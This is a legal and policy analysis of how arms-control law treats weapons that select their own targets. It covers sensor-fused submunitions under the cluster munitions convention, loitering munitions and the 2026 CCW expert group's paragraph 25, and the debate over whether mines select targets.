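The CBU-105, an American guided bomb, releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four spinning, disc-shaped submunitions called Skeets. A Skeet searches for targets with infrared and laser sensors and destroys itself if it finds none within eight seconds. The bomb fails the tests of number and weight. Jenzen-Jones considers it the most precisely delivered of the five weapons, but the tests don't cover the accuracy of the bomb or shell that carries the submunitions.

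There is also some doubt about whether a Skeet engages only one object, because its warhead fires a main slug surrounded by 16 smaller ones, which can hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby. Jenzen-Jones judges that it meets this test but notes that it could strike several targets. The test concerns what the submunition is designed to detect and engage, so it does not necessarily limit who is hurt.

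The RBK-500 SPBE-D, a Russian bomb, clearly fails only the test on the number of submunitions. A Russian rocket carries five submunitions of the same type. Jenzen-Jones concludes that the rocket would fall outside the ban, but this assumes that its submunitions have the self-deactivating feature. A bomb holding ten BONUS submunitions would be a banned cluster munition, even though each submunition would search for a vehicle exactly as it does now.

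The limit applies to each munition, not to each attack. Five BONUS shells release ten submunitions between them, and the convention allows a battery to fire all five at once. Jenzen-Jones points out that a limit per munition may lead armies to fire more munitions, which would increase the chance of an inaccurate shot. He also cites observers who consider the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary. But the limit on number does prevent one badly aimed bomb from releasing dozens of submunitions over the wrong place.

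### Machine selection as a remedy

A sensor-fused munition selects its own target, and in Dublin this counted in its favour. A munition whose submunitions explode where they land cannot qualify for the exemption, however few it carries. In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, an introductory note for the United Nations, Riordan describes the exemption as aimed at weapons that "sense and destroy armoured vehicles". The record of the 26 May debate contains many objections to the exemption, but none to a machine choosing the target.

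The law had treated mines the opposite way. The 1997 convention bans a charge that a person's presence sets off, but not the same charge when an operator fires it. A vehicle's presence sets off a SMArt submunition much as it sets off a magnetic mine. The submunition is not legally a mine, because it was not designed to be placed on or near the ground, but this does not explain why its sensor should count in its favour.

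A better explanation, though the treaties don't give it, is that negotiators compared each weapon with a different alternative. The alternative to a tripwire was a soldier with a switch, who could look before firing, so the automatic trigger removed a human check. For a sensor-fused submunition, the alternative was a bomblet that explodes wherever it lands. No human checks what is under a bomblet, so a sensor that can hold fire adds a check.

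The two weapons also differ in what happens when nothing matches their target profile. The mine stays live and waits, perhaps for years, while the SMArt submunition is supposed to destroy itself before it reaches the ground. The exemption therefore covers a target-selecting weapon only if it searches briefly, over a small area, with few submunitions. Selecting targets was not enough to exempt the CBU-105.

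It is also unclear how much the sensors contribute to limiting the weapons' area effects. Riordan considers it clear that the exempted weapons do not have indiscriminate area effects, but he points to the fact that they may have as few as two submunitions. Two unguided bomblets would also affect a much smaller area than hundreds would. The sensors make the weapon more precise only to the extent that they pick out the right vehicles.

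### Civilian vehicles

There appears to be no public figure for how often these sensors would fire at a civilian vehicle. In Dublin, Venezuela said no evidence ruled out a munition passing every test and still being indiscriminate. Laos, which is heavily contaminated with old submunitions, wanted more specific evidence that the exempted weapons would not cause unacceptable harm, and Jamaica asked for proof of how the exemptions would affect civilians. A year earlier, the ICRC had called on states to judge technical solutions by how they would work in actual use, according to Borrie's 2009 history.

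For SMArt and BONUS, such evidence could not have come from combat. Jenzen-Jones reported in October 2021 that neither had been used in war. US forces did use a similar American shell, SADARM, firing 108 of them in Iraq in 2003 and destroying 48 vehicles. Each shell carries two submunitions, so fewer than one in four submunitions destroyed a vehicle. These figures don't show what happened to the rest, or how the sensors would have responded to a bus or a lorry.

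Jenzen-Jones, citing a 2009 study by the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining, writes that most existing sensor-fused munitions have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones, although newer models do better. Even a perfect match on shape and heat would not settle whether a strike was lawful, because a tank whose crew has just surrendered has the same shape as before and its engine may still be hot.

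The tests on duds do not help with this problem, because they apply to submunitions that fail. Docherty notes that a mine that kills a civilian after a war is still working as designed, whereas an ordinary submunition that does so has malfunctioned. A sensor-fused submunition resembles the mine, because it is also working as designed when it hits a civilian lorry that fits its target profile.

The makers' replies mostly concern other matters. Rheinmetall, a partner in the company that makes SMArt, said its engineers took special care to avoid unexploded ordnance. Bofors, one of the makers of BONUS, has published diagrams of the heat and laser profiles the sensors use. The diagrams show how the munition rejects some objects, but not how often it makes mistakes.

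States and other supporters have relied more on comparisons with other weapons. Australia warned the Dublin conference that too broad a ban might lead to weapons that harm civilians more. Jenzen-Jones argues that sensor-fused munitions are likely to cause less harm to civilians in the target area if armies use them with the same care as other munitions. This is plausible when the alternative is a barrage of ordinary shells. But the harm depends on the area the crew chooses as well as on the sensors, and the comparison does not provide the missing error rate.

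Another reply was that states could correct the exemption later. Canada said states should monitor how new weapons perform and could amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority. Austria, Malta and the ICRC wanted states to report on the exempted weapons. However, the reporting duties that Riordan lists cover cluster munitions, contaminated land and help for victims. SMArt and BONUS are not cluster munitions under the convention, so those duties do not require their owners to publish how well the sensors distinguish a tank from a lorry.

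## Loitering munitions and the 2026 text on autonomous weapons

The treaties on mines and cluster munitions have no rule for loitering munitions, and no other weapons treaty appears to have one. A drone circling over an area is not a mine, because it is not on or near the ground, and if it carries a single warhead, it is not a cluster munition, because it releases no submunitions. An army that uses loitering munitions must still follow the general law of war. The relevant line for these weapons is therefore the one that governments have been drafting for autonomous weapons in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which finished its report in Geneva in September 2026.

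### Two ways to pick a target

The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, works like the radar-seeking drone in the earlier example, circling over an area and then diving at a radar. It identifies target radars by comparing the emissions it detects with a stored library of signals, which is its target profile. A match shows what type of radar is transmitting, but not which unit owns it or who is nearby. According to the Congressional Research Service (2021), the manufacturer describes the Harpy as fully autonomous, and some analysts have argued that it qualifies as a lethal autonomous weapon. Israel has exported it to several countries, including Chile and China.

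Other loitering munitions circle in the same way but send video to an operator, who might decide that a particular truck is carrying ammunition and mark it on the screen. Software may then steer the drone toward the truck as it moves. If the operator sees that the truck is full of villagers, they can choose not to attack it.

In both cases a drone waits and then dives, and the same airframe could be built to do either. The cases differ in who chooses the object the drone hits, and that difference is the basis for the boundary in paragraph 25 of the Geneva report.

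### What paragraph 25 covers

The Group adopted the report by consensus. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, dates the adoption to Friday 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the early hours of 5 September as the end of the talks. Both can be right, since the Chair had suggested that the meeting "stop the clock" on the evening of 4 September.

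Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch read out how the Group understood paragraph 25. The United Nations transcript of his statement, like the others from these talks, comes from speech-recognition software and is not an official record. In outline, paragraph 25 characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as weapons and other components that together are able to identify a target, select it and engage it while no human operator intervenes. Three subparagraphs qualify this characterisation.

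Subparagraph (a) has two sentences with opposite effects. One, the inclusion, keeps a system within the characterisation even if a human has determined "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The other, the exclusion, removes a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or "specific group of targets". Subparagraph (b) keeps a system within the characterisation if someone uses it to damage an object or injure a person without killing anyone. Subparagraph (c) lets governments revise the characterisation later.

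The text's definition covers the Harpy because its crew chooses a set of potential targets, certain types of radar, and the drone finds the particular radar to attack. The definition doesn't cover the video-guided drone when its operator marks a particular truck.

Paragraph 25 determines which systems the later paragraphs apply to, but it does not itself make a weapon illegal. Pakistan's delegate stressed that it prohibits nothing, permits nothing and imposes no obligation (United Nations, 2026, transcript of the morning of 31 August). The later paragraphs contain the prohibitions and the requirements for human judgement and control, so a government that wants to keep a weapon free of those requirements has a reason to argue about what paragraph 25 covers.

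### Verbs, purposes and parts

One argument concerned the verb "identify". Norway told the August meeting that identification had once been an alternative in the list of functions, so a system could qualify without it. Norway called making it one of three cumulative functions "a big concession". The functions were already in dispute in September 2025. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reports that the Chair put forward a revised characterisation during that month's session. By December the rolling text of the CCW GGE on LAWS required all three functions: identify, select and engage.

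When "and" joins the verbs in a definition, each extra verb is one more thing a weapon must be able to do before the definition covers it. For example, South Africa proposed writing "positively identify" because it wanted more certainty that a system had found the right target. Norway sympathised but pointed out that the characterisation would then not cover weapons that can't identify targets reliably, although these ought to cause more concern than weapons that can.

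A larger dispute was whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by what its maker designed it for. Israel and India preferred "designed to" over "can". Israel argued that definitions of weapons rest on design because design reflects intended use, and that governments had already agreed on such language in the CCW's protocols. China went further that afternoon and, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript, wanted to cover only systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". A system for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield might kill someone in extreme circumstances, and China thought a test of capability would wrongly treat it as a lethal autonomous weapon.

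The Chair answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which turned out to be a very effective anti-tank weapon. Norway called design intent "a very fickle thing to prove" and noted that makers design most weapons to produce a physical effect, which armies can use for different purposes. The dispute resembles the one over tilt rods on vehicle mines, where judging a mine by its maker's intention leads to a different result from judging it by its foreseeable behaviour. This time the delegates chose capability. In den Bosch said that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing" and recorded that the Group had considered but not adopted proposals based on design purpose or primary function.

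The reference to capability also helped answer an objection to the word "lethal". The United States, Russia, India and Israel wanted the opening of the paragraph to mention lethality, and the Chair's draft of 31 August added "with lethal force". Panama asked whether this would exclude a weapon that took off a civilian's limb but did not kill them. Switzerland suggested "with force", and Brazil suggested "physical force". Norway had already objected to making a weapon's status depend on a death, since nobody could then classify the weapon until someone had fired it. The Chair answered Norway's objection in his statement of 4 September, which said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them, including the manner of engagement. A drone that can kill people is therefore covered even when its crew uses it against an empty building.

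Delegates also had to settle what counts as one system. The launcher, the drone and the computer that recognises targets may be in three different places. Earlier drafts described a "functionally integrated" combination, which Israel feared would cover sources of information that are not part of the weapon. Russia wanted to be sure the text covered systems whose parts are in separate units. The Chair's compromise referred to components that "operate together", and Pakistan accepted this on the understanding that it includes scattered parts.

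### A class of targets or a specific target

The December 2025 text had an earlier form of the inclusion, which referred to the parameters of the target. It did not have the exclusion. Governments that wanted the exclusion were worried about weapons long in use. Brazil and Norway understood the exclusion as a way to leave out "fire-and-forget" munitions, which an operator aims at a chosen target and which then guide themselves. Norway thought the change made the June 2026 draft "a marked step back".

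The difficulty was with groups of targets. A commander who orders a drone to attack "the enemy tanks in that valley" may mean six tanks that a scout has just counted, or any tank that enters the valley during the next two days. In the first case people have found the targets, but in the second they have described a class of target and left the drone to find its members.

Pakistan argued that an exclusion for groups of targets could cancel the inclusion. Armies usually determine groups of targets by their characteristics, so a crew that programmed in the characteristics of a tank might claim to have determined a group of targets. For Pakistan, the clearest example of what the text should cover was a munition that is sent against a category of objects, over a wide area and for a long time, and chooses its own engagements. If a group defined by characteristics counted as specific, the text would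 not cover even that munition.

The Chair, In den Bosch, proposed to write "specific group of targets". The ICRC wanted "group of specific targets", to make clear that each military objective must be specific even within a group. It warned that "group of targets" could otherwise mean a class, "such as tanks in general". Switzerland, Austria, Norway, Bangladesh and others preferred the ICRC's order. In den Bosch replied that he had chosen his order deliberately. If every member of the group had to be a specific target, the words "group of" would add nothing, and the text could simply read "specific target or targets". Mexico then proposed nearly that wording, and Austria and Switzerland said they could support it.

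Russia rejected the ICRC's word order because, according to the transcript of the interpretation, it feared that the whole group could then count as a target and nobody would have to acquire each element. The ICRC had raised much the same fear about the opposite order. Changing the order is therefore unlikely to settle the matter, and a recorded explanation becomes more useful.

On 4 September, the Chair explained that a specific group is a grouping that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack "have themselves determined", such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified". If they choose only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to identify, select and engage, the system still falls within the definition. This gave the governments that had wanted different wording most of the meaning they sought, but in an explanation rather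 than in the paragraph itself. A government that disliked the result could later argue from the paragraph's wording alone.

On this reading, the six tanks that the scout counted are a specific group, while any tank that enters the valley is a member of a class. The exclusion still leaves some selection to the machine. If a commander identifies a formation of six tanks and sends a drone with one warhead, the drone's software may determine which tank it hits. In that case the drone selects a target in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside the characterisation because people determined the group. The legal boundary therefore depends on how far people narrowed the choice of targets.

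The classification also depends on the particular attack. A drone that can use either a radar library or an operator's mark has the same capability whichever its crew uses, but the exclusion depends on what people did in planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack. Together, the two provisions seem to cover the drone when its crew relies on the library and exclude it when an operator marks a truck. The 1997 mine convention classifies a munition by its design, so the classification does not change from one attack to another.

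There are separate disputes about whether the characterisation covers mines and whether it relies too heavily on the word "selection", as Sari (2026) suspects.

### An assessment that goes out of date

Brazil found a further gap in the exclusion. An ordinary fire-and-forget missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the operator has a fair idea of what will be there when it arrives. A loitering munition with a specific target may search for it for "hours or even days", while the circumstances that justified the attack change. The exclusion would keep such a munition outside the characterisation however long it searched. Brazil proposed applying the exclusion only if the people responsible also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement".

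Ireland explained the reason most clearly, arguing that the longer a system operates "in space and time", the more the operator's assessment of the target degrades. The operator may have made a careful and correct decision, but it was based on the target as it was at that moment.

ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers and returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes. Suppose an operator sees the soldiers at dawn and marks that bus, and the drone loses it behind a hill, keeps searching and finds it at noon with schoolchildren aboard. The drone hits the specific target a human picked, but the strike is an error because the bus returned to civilian use during the six hours after the operator marked it.

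The ICRC uses the bus example for a different purpose, to argue that autonomous weapons should attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. These are much less likely than a bus to become civilian objects while a drone is in the air. How long an assessment stays valid therefore depends on the object. An assessment of a warship may hold for a day, while one of a bus may fail in minutes. Even with a radar, the operator's picture of the surroundings can go out of date, because civilians may arrive after launch.

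Panama, Switzerland, Peru and Mexico supported Brazil's idea, and Norway and New Zealand found it promising. That afternoon the Chair added a shorter version, "and the moment of engagement", to his draft. Pakistan called it the most important improvement in the text and asked him to confirm that the two conditions were cumulative, meaning that a weapon would fall outside the characterisation only if people had determined both the target and the moment of engagement.

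Türkiye read the clause the same way and opposed it for that reason. The definition would now cover a munition that chooses when to strike a target designated by an operator, and Türkiye feared that this could include weapons under continuous human oversight. Nigeria worried instead that the clause would broaden the exclusion. Pakistan and Türkiye had the stronger argument, since a weapon is less likely to be excluded if it must meet two conditions rather than one.

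Singapore objected that a crew launching a missile or torpedo at a moving ship cannot know exactly when the weapon will hit. India made the same point about cruise missiles, and the United Kingdom about mines, loitering munitions and precision-guided munitions. Taken literally, the clause would have covered many of the weapons that the exclusion was meant to leave out. Bangladesh saw the opposite risk, that a crew could satisfy the clause by naming a broad period and letting the system choose when to strike within it.

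Delegates offered several repairs:

- The United Kingdom wanted "circumstances of engagement", and Brazil agreed that circumstances mattered more than the precise time.
- South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances on a battlefield, and suggested "anticipated" or "general" circumstances.
- The United States preferred "the timing of the attack", which would require planners to think about time without naming the exact moment.

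"Circumstances" comes closest to Ireland's concern, because a change in circumstances makes the operator's assessment wrong. But it is the hardest of these terms to check. An inspector can read the launch and strike times from a log, but two officers may disagree about whether the circumstances at the strike were the ones the operator had in mind at launch. India asked what "circumstances of engagement" meant and where the term came from.

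India and Singapore also argued that questions of time belonged in the later paragraphs, which provide for limits on matters such as duration and geographical scope. Those paragraphs apply only to systems inside the characterisation, so they would cover a Harpy but not the drone hunting the bus, which the exclusion has already removed. France answered that weapons outside the characterisation are still subject to international humanitarian law, so there is no legal void. New Zealand wanted the exclusion read narrowly, so that it would not exempt such systems from otherwise relevant safeguards.

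By the end of the day, In den Bosch had reduced the choice to the British and American versions. According to the United Nations transcript of the next session, Germany said that "circumstances" might fit better than "moment". On 3 September the Chair asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25 because he was "still doing some thinking on that" (United Nations, 2026). His explanation on 4 September dealt with who determines the targets and did not mention time or circumstances. The transcript of that session does not show whether the adopted paragraph kept any version of the clause. If it kept none, a munition that searches for one chosen target for two days is outside the characterisation, and Ireland's objection still applies.

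### From the September report to the review conference

The September report disappointed many of the governments that had agreed to it. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria told a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Under one of these paragraphs, states were not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer systems that nobody could use lawfully. The Chair removed it because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounded like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations.

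In August the ICRC had also asked for two additions. One would have restricted autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, a limit that had appeared in earlier drafts. The other would have banned systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or with target profiles that represent people. The quoted wording comes almost directly from the mine treaties. It would have used their trigger test to prohibit some autonomous weapons, whereas paragraph 25 uses selection only to define which weapons are covered.

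The report recommended that the CCW's review conference in November endorse the agreed elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the text, 66 of them parties to the CCW. Those 66 were just over half of the convention's 128 parties, which was not enough under the consensus rule because any party could object.

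States' positions had hardly changed by the preparatory meeting. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate and warned that more deliberation would not resolve the remaining differences. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions and wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. The United Kingdom and China each asked for a mandate that others could support, but neither called for a treaty. Türkiye had already said, on the evening of the adoption, that the group's work should not become a step towards a legally binding instrument.

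The November conference then ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Paragraph 25 is still only a working characterisation, and subparagraph (c) lets governments reopen the exclusion in any later talks.

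## Does a mine select its target?

Governments drafted paragraph 25 for weapons that identify, select and engage a target, but they did not settle whether a mine selects its target. If it does, a spring under a metal plate is enough for target selection, and nearly every victim-activated weapon also selects its targets. If a mine only responds to its victim without selecting it, then victim activation and target selection are different things, and an autonomy scale could test for them separately. Paragraph 25 prohibits nothing, so neither answer would make mines illegal.

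### The case that a mine chooses nothing

In everyday English, to select is to choose between alternatives. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, says this requires several candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision to prefer some over others. A tripwire mine explodes when someone pulls the wire. It has no set of candidates and no way to prefer one person to another. Sari writes that mines and booby-traps typically make "no comparative choice" and only react to their surroundings.

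Sauer, who studies military technology at the Bundeswehr University in Munich, makes the same point about the mechanism in *An Ethical Mine Field?* (2024), writing that a tripwire mine has only two states, "off or on". Sauer concludes that the mine does not select targets and so cannot tell a soldier from a civilian.

If a walker falls into a covered pit, nobody would say that the pit selected the walker. The digger chose the place, and the walker's route led to it. An anti-personnel mine adds an explosive, but it doesn't compare or decide anything either. If the mine still counts as selecting its target, then "select" means only that the harm fell on one person and not another. That is true of every trap, so the word would no longer distinguish machines that have taken over a soldier's task.

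A related argument distinguishes automatic weapons, which carry out fixed instructions, from autonomous ones, which work out for themselves what to attack. Sari reports that the United Kingdom made this kind of distinction in 2018, using the example of Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships use against incoming missiles. In the British view, Phalanx can detect a target from parameters that its controller has specified, but it cannot both detect and select one through its own reasoning. This test excludes mines, but it leaves almost no weapons in the autonomous category. The Harpy also works from parameters that people have specified, so it would fail too, as would most weapons that now find their own targets.

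The US military also leaves mines out of its rules on autonomy. The first version of the Department of Defense's directive, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excludes mines but covers guided munitions that can "independently select and discriminate targets". *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) refers to munitions "capable of automated target selection", and mines are still among the exceptions in the copy that the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) published.

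This exclusion is weak evidence that mines do not select targets. The same list also excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", so an excluded system can still be autonomous. In a September 2025 paper that Sari cites, the US delegation observed that the Geneva discussions had not focused on land mines, for which the 1996 protocol "already provides a sound legal framework". That observation concerns which treaty should govern mines, so it doesn't show whether mines select targets.

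### The case that a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon

The ICRC defines autonomous weapons from the user's point of view. Its definition requires sensors and a target profile but not advanced technology, so a pressure plate with a weight threshold meets it. The ICRC therefore considers mines, except command-detonated ones, to be "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

An officer who lays vehicle mines across a road and an officer who launches a drone to find radars both know what kind of object will set off a strike, but not which object it will be, when it will appear or who will be standing beside it. The law of war places its duties on these officers. A test based on what happens inside the device would treat them differently even though they are missing the same information.

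The comparison with a pit also looks weaker for a vehicle mine. A mine with a threshold of 150 kilograms explodes under a lorry but not under a walker or a bicycle. Someone set the threshold to produce this difference, so the threshold is a criterion, though a poor one.

Part of the disagreement is about what "select" means. In 2015, according to Sari, the ICRC defined selecting a target broadly, as to "search for or detect, identify, track" it. In 2025 it proposed to define identification as scanning the surroundings for possible targets and comparing what is found with a stored profile. This definition would have fitted a mine badly, because a buried pressure plate can be said to match a target to a profile but does not scan for one. The Chair left the definition out of the December 2025 text.

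Like the ICRC's approach, the United States' definition disregards how sophisticated the machine is. In a submission to the United Nations, the United States saw no use in defining these weapons by "levels" of autonomy or by technical criteria that new technology may make obsolete. If sophistication is irrelevant, a mine's simplicity cannot be the reason the definition excludes it.

In August 2026 the ICRC proposed a ban, paragraph 35 bis, that repeats the mine treaties' phrase "presence, proximity or contact" and then adds weapons "the target profile of which otherwise represents" a person. The word "otherwise" implies that a trigger responding to a person's presence is already one kind of target profile. The ban would cover weapons "designed or used" in this way, whereas the 1997 convention covers only weapons designed that way. The ban would therefore apply to an anti-vehicle drone that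 a crew had set to attack people, whatever its maker had intended.

The ICRC's main reason is that a profile of a person leaves out too much. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look like one about to shoulder it. The ICRC also fears that police forces would adopt such weapons, and that armed groups and criminals would obtain them. But paragraph 35 bis would apply only to systems that paragraph 25 already covers, so it would apply to an anti-personnel mine only if the mine identifies and selects a target, which is the point in dispute.

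### From a tripwire to a homing torpedo

Some mines fall between a tripwire and a drone in how they select targets. The German PARM, an anti-tank mine with 1980s technology, sits beside a route and fires a shaped charge into the side of a tank. Its sensor is a thin fibre-optic cable, and pressure on the cable changes how much light passes through. A car can cross safely, but a tank squeezes the cable enough to fire the mine. Sauer considers such anti-tank mines autonomous, "albeit crude", because the mine itself selects and engages the target.

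This makes it hard to keep the tripwire mine in a separate category. A PARM also either fires or does not. Cars do not set it off, but pedestrians do not set off a buried pressure plate with a high threshold, and a rabbit does not set off a stiff tripwire. Each device tests whatever touches it, and the tests differ in how much they exclude.

Sauer then imagines a PARM with AI. It has a heat-sensing camera, a microphone and a machine-learning model as well as the cable, and it fires only at something with the weight, outline, heat and sound of a Russian T-72 tank. Its operators can switch it off remotely. Sauer notes that a heavy civilian truck with a pebble stuck in its tyre might press hard enough on one spot of the old mine's cable to set off the charge. The new mine would also check whether the truck looked and sounded like a tank.

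The improvement could be large. Suppose each of the four tests, used alone, would wrongly accept one civilian truck in ten. If the errors were independent, all four together would wrongly accept one truck in 10,000. The real rate would probably be higher, because a truck as heavy as a tank is also likely to be loud and hot. An enemy might also find a way to fool the model, which is why Sauer considers keeping the cable as a safeguard.

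Even so, the four tests together produce a single result, match or no match, for one object at a time. Sauer accepts that the extra sensors do not change whether the mine selects its target, because the old mine already did. In his view, they give people more control, since a commander can better foresee what the mine will hit. A scale that raised a weapon's autonomy level for every added sensor would therefore rank the more controllable mine as more autonomous.

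In the comparative sense of the word, a device chooses when it can pass over one object that matches its profile in favour of another. Suppose a vehicle mine tracks three approaching tanks by sound. If it fires at the first one to come within range, it is only matching. If its software lets the first tank pass in order to hit the command vehicle behind it, the mine is choosing, although it has not moved. To do this, the software needs a rule for ranking matches, which a more detailed profile of a tank would not provide.

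The American CAPTOR naval mine waits under water like other naval mines, but when it detects a submarine, it releases a homing torpedo. The torpedo then has to find and follow a target, and if two submarines were close together, its guidance would determine which one it hit. Sari distinguishes the Harpy from a mine because the Harpy actively searches for targets, while a mine waits for its victim to set it off. By that standard, CAPTOR acts as a mine until it releases the torpedo, which then acts as a target-selecting weapon.

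The standard is also hard to reconcile with the idea that selecting means comparing. If only one radar is transmitting, the Harpy has nothing to compare it with and dives at it. Sari still counts this as genuine selection, because the drone has scanned an area and matched what it found. A vehicle mine also does matching, so the remaining difference is that the Harpy flies over an area to search it.

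Sari's other main example is the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb that can recognise types of target from images. A pilot normally assigns a target to each bomb, but Sari supposes that a crew sends the weapon to look for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. The weapon would rank the targets it found and divide the attack among them, which is choosing by any definition. He adds that if such a weapon adjusted its own profiles, it would be harder to tell whether it was applying people's description of a lawful target or rewriting it. A profile could then take over some of the choosing, but this would be because the machine could change it, not because of how much detail it contained.

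### Selection as shared work

Sari argues more broadly that people and machines share the work of selecting a target, so asking which of them does it is the wrong question. His model is NATO's procedure for planned strikes, in which every stage rules out some possible targets. Political leaders approve the kinds of target that planners may consider. Analysts find candidates, collect intelligence on them and check how reliable it is. Reviewers confirm that each candidate is a lawful target, and commanders rank the ones that pass. Just before firing, the crew confirms that the object in front of it is the one on the list.

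Existing autonomous weapons take over only the last part of this process. With the Harpy, people decide that hostile radars are lawful targets, compile the library of signals and set how close a match must be. The drone does the rest. Sari therefore thinks governments should worry less about whether to list "identify" beside "select" and more about which tasks people finish before activation. He finds at least five meanings of "identify" in the Geneva debates:

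- detecting that something is there
- confirming that it is the target people have already chosen
- matching it against a profile
- building the profile beforehand
- judging that the object is a lawful target

A vehicle mine detects a vehicle and crudely matches it against a weight threshold. The designer sets the threshold and an officer chooses the road, then the pressure plate determines which of the vehicles that might come is hit. The mine does only a tiny part of the target selection, but it is the same kind of part that the Harpy does. Sari does not draw this conclusion and believes that people who liken the Harpy to a mine overlook crucial differences. However, his account of selection as a series of filters supports the comparison better than it supports his claim that mines typically apply no discriminating criteria.

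### What nobody can verify in advance

The analysis matters legally because of a duty in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are military objectives. Sari divides this duty into four parts:

1. Gather information about the possible target.
2. Assess how reliable the information is.
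3. Decide whether the target is lawful.
4. Confirm that the object about to be hit is the one that the other steps concerned.

Sari calls the last part individuation, which means singling out an individual object. He argues that the duty applies to that object, not to its class. Rocket launchers are military objectives, but a commander cannot tell from this whether a sensor has found a launcher or, as he puts it in his Lieber Institute article, an ice-cream van. One of his legal precedents is the trial over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

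An operator who picks out a particular truck can complete all four parts before launching a weapon at it. If the weapon finds its own target, there is no particular object for anyone to single out before activation. Sari concludes that the weapon has to single it out. The same applies to proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. Nobody can make that comparison without knowing what the weapon will hit and what is nearby.

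The ICRC takes the opposite view, that people must judge whether an attack is lawful by the time they activate the weapon. It holds that they cannot delegate this judgement to a machine, and an autonomous weapon acts without them after activation. The ICRC therefore treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a human activates the weapon. As support, it cites the 1996 protocol, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when someone lays a mine, not when the mine explodes.

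On this view, a commander has to foresee every strike the weapon could make, which is feasible only if few strikes are possible. The ICRC therefore wants autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, only in places without civilians, and within limits on duration, area and number of strikes.

Sari objects to the ICRC's view that machines may perform technical tasks but not legal ones. He argues that verification does not divide that way, because a sensor that matches a vehicle to a profile is already doing part of what the law requires. He also argues that a commander cannot verify an object that the weapon has yet to find. The ICRC itself insists that attackers keep gathering information during an attack. If the attack begins at activation, something must gather that information from then on, and Sari writes that in a weapon that selects its own targets, "that something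 is the machine". He argues that the ICRC's position implies that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, a conclusion that a few scholars accept but the ICRC does not.

The ICRC's position paper predates Sari's articles, but a reply to them can be drawn from it. The ICRC wants users to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it, as far as this is feasible, so a person watching a video feed could do some of the checking after activation. Sari complains that bringing people back in slows the weapon down, but that is a practical drawback. His objection has more force where supervision is not feasible, because the ICRC would then accept a self-destruct mechanism, which does no checking.

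Sari also relies on the ICRC's statement that attackers may not classify objects in advance. But in that statement the ICRC makes an exception, "to some extent", for objects that are military by nature, which are the only targets it would allow.

A commander may not need to know which vehicle will set off the weapon if every vehicle that could do so is a lawful target. An officer who controls a closed strip of border can have good reason to believe that only enemy tanks will cross it, but the same belief about a public road would be reckless. This fits the argument in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants mainly regulates how armies use weapons, not the weapons themselves. Sari would presumably answer that predicting what will cross a strip of land does not verify the object that arrives.

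Vehicle mines make that answer hard for Sari to defend, though this argument is new to the comparison. If only the weapon can single out an object after activation, and a mine selects nothing, then neither a person nor a machine singles out the vehicle that the mine destroys. Yet the treaties permit vehicle mines. One explanation is that the pressure plate singles out the vehicle, so the mine performs part of target selection. The other is that an officer can satisfy the duty beforehand by knowing what will come down the road, as the ICRC holds. Sari could reply that mines have their own rules, but the 1996 protocol applies those rules when a soldier places the mine, before any vehicle has arrived, which fits the ICRC's approach better than his.

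### Naming an object and naming a class

People who argue about whether a mine "selects" its target often have different features in mind, and a device can have one of these features without the others. In the table, PARM refers to the real mine, and the SPICE-250 entry assumes that the weapon works as Sari supposes.

| Device | Ignores some objects it senses | Moves to find or follow a target | Can prefer one match to another | A human has named the object |
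|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tripwire mine | Hardly | No | No | No |
| PARM | Yes | No | No | No |
| CAPTOR | Yes | After releasing its torpedo | Possibly | No |
| Harpy | Yes | Yes | If several radars transmit | No |
| SPICE-250 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile fired at a chosen ship | Yes | Yes | Not its task | Yes |

Devices vary by degree in how much they ignore, from a wire that almost anything can pull to a profile that only one model of tank fits. Movement and preference among targets appear at different points. The clearest break is between the missile and everything above it, because the missile's operator has named a specific object, while the users of the other devices have named at most a class of objects and left events or software to determine which one.

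Authorities that disagree about mines agree that it matters whether a person chose the specific target. The US directive, as Sari quotes it, reserves the term "semi-autonomous" for weapons intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups "selected by an operator". Paragraph 25 excludes a weapon when people have determined its specific target, and Sari wants to keep that exclusion. The ICRC's whole concern arises because the user does not choose the particular person or object.

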